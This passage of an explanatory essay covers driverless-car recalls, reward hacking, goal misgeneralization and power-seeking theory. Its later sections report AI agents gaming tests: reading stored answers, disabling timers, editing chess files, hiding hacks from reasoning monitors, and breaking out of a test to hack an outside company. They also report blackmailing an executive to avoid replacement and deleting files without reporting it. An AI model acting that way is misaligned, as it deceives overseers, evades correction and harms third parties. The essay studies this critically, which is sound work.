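Most cars received the faulty version in mid-September, and the first known incident happened on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles in December, and reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

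Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers, but that the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more violations in November, after the update. The district counted 19 violations in all and asked Waymo not to drive when children travel to and from school. Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it would comply. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

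An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause, a remote worker's mistake. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a worker in Michigan about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Many people would want the software to request human help when it is unsure, as it did here.

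On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the 2025 fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA keeps the incident total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which also quotes Waymo as saying it has had no citations since March.

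The fix may have helped even though most incidents came after it. The faulty version was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and nearly a year has passed since. If Waymo's cars had passed ten stopped buses in those nine weeks and eleven in the next 30 weeks of school, most of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen by two-thirds. Without the dates of the incidents and the number of times the cars met a stopped bus, nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can tell whether the fix worked.

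Even so, if the same fault in every car had caused all the incidents, a complete fix should have ended them. They continued, so either the fix missed some situations or the cars also passed buses for other reasons, such as the remote worker's mistake. Identical violations can have different causes, and an engineer who assumes they share one cause will repair only that one.

### What a shared fleet changes

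Waymo's cars run nearly the same software, so a fault in one is probably in all of them. When a human driver misjudges a flooded road, by contrast, we learn little about the next driver.

If each of 3,000 cars fails on one day in 1,000, and the failures are independent, about three cars fail each day, and more than ten very rarely fail on the same day. But if all the cars share a fault that some condition triggers across the whole city on one day in 1,000, all 3,000 fail on that day and none fail on the others. The average is still three failures a day, but the failures are what engineers call correlated. A city can cope with a few stranded cars every day much more easily than with thousands at once.

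On 19 April 2026, five Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs that closed freeway ramps and entered planned construction zones, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Another had done so eight days earlier. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put countermeasures in place. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. The software had failed to recognize the construction, or had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Seven such failures in one region on one day were very unlikely to be independent. The measures taken after Phoenix had evidently not covered what happened in California, much as KataGo's defence against one ring of stones left it open to a larger one.

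A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed that a fleet can also fail together by being cautious. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and many Waymos stopped and blocked streets. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that the requests backed up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Asking for help is a sensible rule for one car, but the designers had set it up when the fleet was smaller, and its weakness appeared only when a large fleet followed it at once.

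Staying put when in doubt can prevent some accidents but cause other harm, so designers have to rank one danger against another. It would have prevented the dragging in San Francisco and many of the school-bus violations. In the power cut, however, cars that stayed where they were caused the trouble, and they could have delayed an ambulance. Cruise's pull-over routine and Waymo's rule about priority vehicles both existed to avoid that kind of harm.

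Sharing software also has a large advantage, because one failure can lead to a correction in every car. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo restricted where and when all 3,791 vehicles could drive if there was a risk of flooding on faster roads. This was a stopgap, and the company was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report in May. After the construction incidents, Waymo took until 29 June to update the whole fleet.

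A fleet also uncovers rare faults sooner. Cruise expected its post-collision fault to endanger someone once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo's fleet drove two million miles a week in 2025, and at that pace a fault that rare would show up after about 5 to 50 weeks on average. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would need at least a thousand years to cover the same distance. But a company finds faults this way only after somebody is hurt or nearly hurt, and only if it recognizes the fault. Software updates can also spread new faults across a fleet, as happened when Waymo's school-bus problem reached its cars in a routine release.

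### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Individual accidents can't show whether driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries, according to NHTSA, which opened an investigation. Human drivers also hit children in such circumstances, so comparing the two requires knowing how often each does.

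In December 2025, Waymo said that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). For this type of comparison, analysts divide the fleet's crashes by the miles it has driven and set the result against a rate for human drivers, which they estimate from police records and traffic counts in the same areas. They may also raise the human rate to allow for crashes that people don't report to the police.

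Each step can be disputed. Driverless cars may drive on different streets or at different hours from human drivers. The correction for unreported crashes is an estimate. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car could beat it and still drive less safely than a sober, attentive person. Waymo also has an obvious interest in the result.

These objections would probably not reverse a twelvefold difference. If a fairer comparison halved the human rate, Waymo's cars would still have a sixth as many such crashes per mile. They probably injure fewer pedestrians than average human drivers would on the same roads. The figure is much less informative about deaths, which are too rare to compare as precisely.

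The crash rate also leaves out some of the behaviour described above. Waymo's 12 school-bus citations involved no collisions, so they don't count towards it, although passing a bus while children cross is dangerous. The usual margins of error also assume that crashes happen independently, as they more or less do among human drivers, but the cars in a fleet share software. If a rare condition could make hundreds of them fail together, a long record without such a failure would make the average crash rate look lower and more certain than it is. The record also combines many versions of the software, so it is weak evidence about a fault introduced recently.

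### Whether any car worked against its operators

None of the cars in these cases pursued a goal against the people in charge of it. In Tempe, the software gave up control as soon as the operator turned the wheel, 0.02 seconds before the impact. After the Cruise crash, emergency crews asked the company's remote staff to keep the taxi still, and it did not move again. The Waymo in Austin acted on a remote worker's wrong answer. Nothing in the recall reports suggests that any car tried to get around the limits Waymo placed on its fleet.

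People had also chosen the goals that led to harm. Cruise's designers wanted its taxis to pull over after some collisions, and Waymo's wanted its cars to keep out of the way of buses. These goals were reasonable in most situations, and the designers could read them in their own software and change how they were ranked. A goal that a system has learned from a badly chosen reward is a harder problem, because nobody may have written it down.

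This offers little reassurance about more capable systems. The cars plan over short stretches of road, and nothing in these reports suggests that they could represent their operators' intentions, let alone hide anything from them. A controller that can't deceive or resist anyone won't do either, whatever its goals are. The cars' failures are also easy to notice, because collisions are obvious and school buses carry cameras. An AI agent that moved a firm's records to the wrong country might go on doing so unnoticed for months, while every measure its owners looked at improved.

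Better perception would have prevented the worst harm in both Tempe and San Francisco. Software that reliably recognized pedestrians would have braked for the woman with the bicycle in Tempe and kept the car still while the other woman was under it in San Francisco. Accidents like these should become rarer as systems become more capable, but other kinds may not. The school-bus fault appeared when Waymo changed how its cars predict what other road users will do, a change presumably meant as an improvement.

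The public record also depends heavily on what companies disclose. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA about the San Francisco crash left out the dragging, though more than 100 of its employees knew about it before the company had finished briefing regulators and the press. Koopman thinks this silence did more than the crash to end Cruise's operations.

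## How does competent pursuit of a wrong goal cause harm?

When a controller has learned a goal that nobody specified, its skill can add to the harm, because a skilful controller is more likely to find the rare actions that earn a high reward but that its designers would hate.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Suppose the delivery firm has its van try many ways of driving and keep whichever is most punctual. At first the van learns to avoid wrong turns and roadworks, so its punctuality and its driving improve together. After that, most of the remaining ways to be more punctual involve driving on the pavement. The firm is still using the same measure, but selecting further for punctuality now favours trips the firm would reject.

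Ordinary measurement noise causes a milder problem, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, express as a formula. Assume that true quality and noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. Among options with a measured score of m, the average true quality is

m × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, only half of any measured gain is real. The firm would be disappointed, but a higher score would still mean a better van on average. For true quality to fall, the link between measure and quality has to change at the extremes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a measure that favours long answers because, among ordinary answers, the longer ones are usually better. Past a certain length, extra words add nothing, but the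 measure still rewards them.

### How far a proxy can be pushed

AI companies often train language models with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a language model is optimized too strongly for a reward model's score. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller reward models, as proxies, on its judgements of 100,000 pairs of answers. They then selected for answers that scored well on a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

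They did this in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To measure how far the answers had moved from the starting model's, they took the square root of a standard statistical measure called the KL divergence. With this distance written as d, the gain in gold score was

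best-of-n: R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here a sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and b sets how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b), and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1).

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so each distance corresponds to a number of answers. The table uses invented values, a = 1 and b = 0.25.

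| Answers per question (n) | Distance d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 147 | 2 | 1 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Going from 147 answers to 22,000 doubles the optimization power, from about 7 bits to 14 measured by the proxy's ranking of the answers, and loses a quarter of the gain. The proxy score rises throughout, so someone who saw only that score would think the answers were still improving. The last row is an extrapolation, since the real tests stopped at 60,000 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results from there up to 60,000.

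Larger proxies had a smaller b, and more training data also helped. In a comparison of only two sizes, the larger language model did not exploit the proxy more. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as with 1.2 billion. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In those tests, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

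Both studies used a model's judgement instead of people's. Gao and colleagues also caution that their language models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose, and that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

### Controllers that score higher and do worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied the same problem in simulated controllers. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four tasks (road traffic, blood sugar, epidemic policy and an Atari game), trained agents on each reward, and then scored the agents on a separate "true" reward. To vary capability, they mostly changed the size of the agents' networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

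In one traffic task, the agent controls a car that has to join a busy highway. The designers want short journeys for everybody, but the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. If one of 20 cars travelling at 25 metres per second stops and the other 19 speed up to 28, the average speed rises to 26.6, even though the passenger in the stopped car never arrives.

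With five of the nine rewards, larger networks did worse on the true reward. In four of these cases, the true reward fell suddenly. On the slip road, for example, the agent switched to a different strategy once its network passed a certain size. Tests on smaller networks would have given little warning. Increasing other kinds of capability had similar effects. In another traffic task, an agent with finer control of acceleration earned about the same proxy reward but a lower true reward. In the Atari game, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

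A flawed reward can cause this kind of harm even if it looks sound. In most of the tasks Pan and colleagues studied, the proxy reward was positively correlated with the true reward, but agents still increased the proxy at the expense of the true reward. The researchers also tried to detect the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task.

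Some of the "true" rewards are debatable. In the epidemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions early, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. It did worse only because the true reward also counted the political damage from acting before people could see the danger. In the blood-sugar task, larger networks gave more insulin and lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but the true reward was based on the patient's total expense. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. Many patients would prefer the safer, more expensive treatment. The slip-road case is much clearer, because nobody wants a car that never merges.

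Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking, their term for exploiting a flawed reward, to become more pronounced as AI systems grew, unless developers took countermeasures. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. The sudden changes in Pan's tasks support this claim. Gao's curves are evidence against it, but Gao and colleagues fitted them to a gold score, while a company that trains a model on human preferences usually has only a limited sample of human judgements.

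### The wrong goal from the right reward

Even a reward that correctly describes what designers want can produce a controller with a different goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the best-known example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over pits and monsters to reach a coin. The agent earned its reward by getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still handled the obstacles well but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

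"Get the coin" and "get to the end" had earned identical rewards on every training level, so training did not favour the first over the second. Maier and colleagues point out that any finite set of examples leaves this kind of ambiguity, since far more rules fit the examples than fit the whole world. They mention an image classifier that learned to recognize insects partly by the leaves behind them.

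The robot policies that reached for an object's old position mostly lost their skill when the scene changed, but the CoinRun agent kept its skill and used it to reach the wrong place.

Later work showed how pursuing a wrong goal competently could do damage. Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the correct order alongside a partner that already knew the order. The agent learned to follow its partner. When its new partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe the penalties it received.

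Other results are more encouraging. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in a few per cent of the training levels made the failure much rarer. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network that had learned to find cheese in the corner of a maze and tended to head for the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They found 11 parts of the network that tracked the cheese, and could partly steer the network to other places by altering those parts. The network had therefore learned something about cheese too, so it is too simple to describe its goal as the corner.

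### Why many goals make power useful

The firm can correct the pavement van once somebody has seen it on the pavement, unless the van can prevent the correction. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced systems would tend to resist correction whatever their goals were. His example is a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers take special care, it will resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off, and it will also try to acquire resources. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence, because some of the same means are useful for very different goals.

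Turner, Smith and colleagues expressed part of the idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose a machine can either shut down, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Give each of the four outcomes a random value between 0 and 1. Each is equally likely to be the best, so a perfect planner stays on in three cases out of four. The paper defines a position's power, roughly, as the value a perfect planner can expect from it, averaged over possible goals. That average is 0.5 for shutting down and 0.75 for staying on.

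The theorems extend this to much larger problems. If one choice leaves open several copies of the options that another leaves open, then for most ways of assigning value to outcomes, a far-sighted perfect planner will prefer the first choice.

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues, without counting goals, that if the goals of certain systems are even partly wrong, gaining power will be a good plan for them in some situations. These systems meet three conditions: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as hacking or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and their plans rest on a realistic model of what they would gain or lose by having power. Carlsmith adds that companies have strong incentives to build such systems, and that making their goals safe may be much harder than making the systems look useful. The delivery van does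 not meet the third condition at all, because it has no model of being switched off.

### Objections to the argument

In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad finds that the leading theorems about power-seeking don't establish that AI agents are likely to disempower humanity. A theorem about most possible goals covers vast numbers of goals that no training process would produce. It also concerns perfect planners, whereas trained networks are imperfect and may not plan at all. Turner and a co-author later extended the result to a broader class of decision-makers, but Turner has warned against using the theorems to predict what trained systems will do. "Power" in the theorems means keeping options open, which a machine can often do without taking anything from anyone.

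J. Dmitri Gallow tested the idea with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagined a rational agent with randomly chosen desires and asked which choices it would tend to make. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, keep its present desires, and prefer choices that allow more choices later. He did not find a general tendency to acquire resources or improve itself, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support for expecting catastrophe. But an agent that protects its present desires would resist correction, which is the part of Omohundro's argument that matters most for a controller with a wrong goal. An agent that leaves less to chance would also not be erratic.

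Maier and colleagues base their version of the argument on training instead of random goals. Optimization favours whatever keeps high-scoring results within reach. A control that restricts a system rules out some of those results, so a system that can get round the control can score higher. Developers could reward systems for accepting control, but Maier and colleagues answer that developers can't specify or instil this reliably. This reply needs more support, because every trained system departs a little from its intended objective and most have never resisted control. The argument therefore depends on how strongly developers optimize and on whether resistance earned reward in training, and general reasoning can't settle either.

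Together, these criticisms defeat the claim that nearly any capable agent will seek to dominate people. They weaken Carlsmith's narrower claim much less, because a system that can plan and knows its situation is dangerous if it has even one goal that power would help it achieve.

### Reward hacking in frontier models

Capable language-model agents have exploited flaws in how their work is scored. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, describes many cases involving OpenAI's o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). One task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software compared the program's output with a correct answer it had already calculated. Instead of doing the work, o3's program searched the computer's memory for that answer and returned it. It also disabled the function that made the timer wait for the chip to finish, so the program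 appeared extremely fast.

METR found such behaviour in 0.7% of o3's runs on one set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests this was perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks, which were also harder.

o3 often had the information it needed to behave better. After it planned the trick with the stored answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On another task, METR added instructions such as not to cheat, and o3 still planned to cheat in most of the 20 attempts with each instruction. It did so in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists and having real-world consequences. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people who had tried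 its tasks, even though they were paid more for higher scores.

The wording of the instruction may matter more than those results suggest. In *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, a small replication, o3 cheated in all ten runs. Clearer instructions made no difference, but an instruction with more detail about the situation reduced the cheating to three runs in ten.

Palisade Research, another testing group, had models play chess against Stockfish, a program they can't beat. In *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, Ward (2026) reports that o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board, and never won fairly. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs.

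Newer models still do this. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. On one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute published results for five models on hacking exercises, in which a model must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. They looked up solutions online, attacked systems outside the exercise or probed the testing software for answers.

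In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published the results of 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one that closely resembles the case of the office agent that deleted old backups. A firm asks an agent to free space in shared storage, and the agent deletes a 9,100-megabyte file that another team is still using, then finishes without reporting it.

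| Test | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| METR, software tasks (2025) | o3 | 0.7% |
| Palisade, chess (2025) | o3 | 88% |
| AI Security Institute, hacking exercises (July 2026) | GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |
| Gray Swan, workplace scenarios (December 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

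The institute's percentages come from 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, and several of Gray Swan's come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Figures from different tests can't be compared directly because they depend heavily on the task. Those for o3 alone range from under 1% to 88%. The figures don't show, for instance, that OpenAI cut cheating from 12.6% to 0.8% in five months.

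Comparisons within a single test are fairer, and they don't support a simple rule that more capable models cheat more. Gray Swan's seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which include the strongest available. The AI Security Institute attributes much of the difference between models to how developers train them. Pan and colleagues' forecast applied only if no countermeasures were taken, so the low rates don't refute it. They do show that developers can reduce the kinds of cheating that testers know how to detect.

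### Whether cheating is a goal or a habit

A model that cheats may be pursuing a high score, or it may have picked up habits that earned reward in training. The difference matters because a system with a goal will look for another way to achieve it when someone blocks the first.

Some evidence suggests that models cheat out of habit. On one programming task, o3 often wrote code to read an answer file that didn't exist. METR counted this as reward hacking because the model had probably learned the behaviour by cheating in training, but it didn't raise the score. *Why do models task game* reports that models that cheat more as agents also tend to invent plausible answers more often when asked impossible questions, such as ones about software that doesn't exist. A general tendency to bluff could explain both behaviours, but so could a developer's priorities. When these models misdescribe their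 work, their written reasoning often contains no plan to deceive.

Other cases look more like the pursuit of a goal. In one of the AI Security Institute's exercises, a mistake in the set-up made the task impossible. The model kept trying other routes and eventually wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems. This set off a security alert but caused no damage. An agent that finds new ways round each obstacle fits Flint's description of an optimizing system, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone.

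According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

### Experiments on conflicting goals

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested how 16 models from several developers act when their instructions or their continued operation conflict with a company's plans. In the best-known scenario, a model runs the email system of a fictional firm. It reads that an executive will replace the model with another system that afternoon and is having an affair.

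Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, some models leaked confidential plans when the firm's new strategy conflicted with the goal in their instructions, even though nobody had threatened to replace them. Without a conflict or a threat, models almost never misbehaved. Telling them not to use personal information as leverage made blackmail less common but didn't end it.

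This supports part of the argument about power. The models acted as though staying in operation was a means to finish their task, and they used the leverage they had. But Anthropic had built the scenario so that blackmail was nearly the only way to avoid replacement, and had placed the necessary secret in the inbox. The results show that these models could resort to blackmail, but provide little evidence of how often they would face a situation that prompts it.

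### Hidden shortcuts in a Google training run

Developers can often spot cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. The reasoning of o3, for example, usually described its tricks openly. METR warned in 2025 that punishing a model whenever a monitor caught it cheating might teach it to cheat in ways the monitor couldn't detect. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

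Google analysed a small training run in which the process that scored the model's answers also put pressure on its written reasoning. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning.

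If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of hacking, then by these figures silent hacks became about four times as common, while openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth. Someone who judged progress by the reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement in a model that was cheating more. This is another example of Goodhart's law, where the proxy is the monitor's view of the reasoning.

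The run was not part of any model that Google released. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Argon itself did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

### Staged tests and real use

Nearly all of these rates come from tests, several of which were designed to tempt the model, so the rates can overstate how often models misbehave in real work. A model may also treat a test as a puzzle in which any trick is fair, especially when the task is to break into a computer.

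Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. If other models behave similarly, low rates of harmful behaviour in tests may partly reflect their ability to recognize a test. The figures don't prove that the belief caused the difference, because the model's reasoning may have varied in other ways between the two groups.

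There is much less evidence from real use. In 2025, Anthropic said it knew of no case of this kind of blackmail or leaking outside experiments. METR judged the cheating it had seen to be fairly harmless, because the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. Neither observation is good evidence about subtle cheating, which users might not notice or report, and there is no public figure for how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

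At least one test has since done harm outside the laboratory. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents was taking a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had staged in a controlled environment. InternetUA reports that the agents broke out and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and had no part in the test, to look for the answers.

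## When AI agents fail, are their errors random or systematic?

An AI agent that cheats on some runs of a task and not on others mixes systematic and random error, and statisticians have a standard way to measure the proportions. They split a system's mean squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the average error over many runs in the same situation. Variance is the average squared distance between each run's error and that average.

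Suppose the delivery van should stop at a customer's gate. The table compares three versions of it.

| Where the van stops | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 m past the gate | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 m short or 2 m past, at random | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 m past or 3 m past, at random | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. The van that always overshoots and the one that misses on either side are equally inaccurate, but they need different repairs. Moving the target back by 2 metres would make the first van stop exactly at the gate, but the second would stop 4 metres short on half its trips, which would double its mean squared error.

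### The 2023 survey

Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher who later co-wrote *The Hot Mess of AI*, suggested in 2023 that smarter systems behave less coherently. He observed that people are the cleverest animals, yet they change their goals and sabotage themselves. Those who fear that a superintelligent machine would single-mindedly pursue a wrong goal assume that it would behave more coherently than people do.

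He tested the idea by surveying 14 colleagues with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning, without telling them his hypothesis. Four people listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five ranked the whole list by intelligence. Six ranked it by coherence, which the instructions described in several ways, such as how well one fixed goal could explain the entity's behaviour and how far the entity was from being "a hot mess". On average, entities ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent, and this held for living creatures, organisations and machine learning models.

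Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study and listed several weaknesses. The raters agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question about coherence differently. Sensible actions can also look incoherent to someone who doesn't understand them, as a strong chess program's moves can to a weak player. A less coherent system may still achieve more if it is more capable. If effectiveness is roughly capability multiplied by the fraction of it that serves one goal, a system with a capability of 10 and a fraction of 0.8 scores 8, while one with 100 and 0.3 scores 30.

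One reader of Sohl-Dickstein's essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* noted that this idea of coherence favours simple responses to a stimulus. The essay puts a thermostat among the most coherent systems. In another comment, a reader suggested asking instead how much influence a system exerts on its surroundings. Both points seem right. The survey mostly shows that people find it harder to sum up the goals of complicated things, and a company with many conflicting goals can do far more damage than a thermostat.

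### How the Hot Mess experiments measured error

Hägele and colleagues, whose research began in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, replaced opinions with measurements. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3, all of which were available by the summer of 2025. They used these tasks:

- two sets of multiple-choice questions, GPQA (advanced science) and MMLU (57 subjects)
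- SWE-bench Verified, 500 programming tasks in which an agent repairs real software and automatic tests check the result
- safety questions, which ask, for example, whether a model would accept changes to its training objectives
- a synthetic task for small networks that the researchers trained themselves

The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question, because the overall estimates settled at about that number. For GPQA and MMLU, they asked each question with ten different sets of example questions before it and took three answers for each set. The "random" error on these tests therefore combines chance with sensitivity to the wording of the prompt.

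The programming tests show most simply how the measure works. If an agent passes a test in a share p of its runs, then

error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

Dividing the variance by the error gives an error-incoherence of p, the pass rate. An agent that passes a test in 27 of 30 runs has an error-incoherence of 0.9 on that test, because its failures depart from its usual behaviour. If it passes in only 3 of 30 runs, the figure is 0.1, because it usually fails.

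On multiple-choice questions, the researchers asked the leading models for the probability that each answer was correct. The error is −ln of the probability given to the right answer. The bias is the error of a central forecast, which is the geometric average of all the runs, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. The rest of the average error is variance. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives the right one a probability of 0.9 on one run and 0.1 on the next. The central forecast is 0.5, the average error is 1.20 and the bias is 0.69, so error-incoherence, the share of the error due to variance, is about 0.42. Although the two runs favour opposite answers, more than half of the error counts as bias because the central forecast is split evenly between them.

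### Longer attempts and more random errors

In every model and task that Hägele and colleagues tested, errors became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question that had more reasoning than the median with those that had less. Accuracy was nearly the same in both groups, but errors in the longer attempts were much more random.

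*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that longer attempts might vary more no matter who wrote them. For many questions, a short argument may justify only one or two of the answers, while a long one could make almost any of them look plausible. The correlation between length and variation is still enough to predict how an agent will fail on similar tasks, but its cause is uncertain.

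Another experiment suggests that longer reasoning does not itself make errors more random. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model reason for longer, accuracy improved, and errors became slightly less random for every model except Sonnet 4. A model that reasons for unusually long at a fixed setting may do so because it is struggling.

Hägele and colleagues also suggest that random deviations build up over a long task unless something corrects them. This can't be the whole explanation, because steady deviations build up faster. A van that drifts a centimetre left or right at random on each of 100 steps will typically end up about 10 centimetres off course, while one that drifts a centimetre left every time will end up a metre off. Variance grows in proportion to the number of steps, and bias² in proportion to the square of that number, so by this reasoning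 alone, errors should become less random as tasks get longer. They could become more random if the agent corrects steady drift, or if small early differences lead it to take different steps later.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) gives evidence that agents from 11 model families take different paths when they repeat a task. Successful runs of a task tend to use tools in much the same way, whichever model is used. Some runs gradually depart from that path because of random choices, not a single early mistake. This conclusion assumes that the differences between an agent's runs come from chance alone. The study also finds tasks on which an agent takes the wrong path and fails every time, so systematic failure is still common enough to matter.

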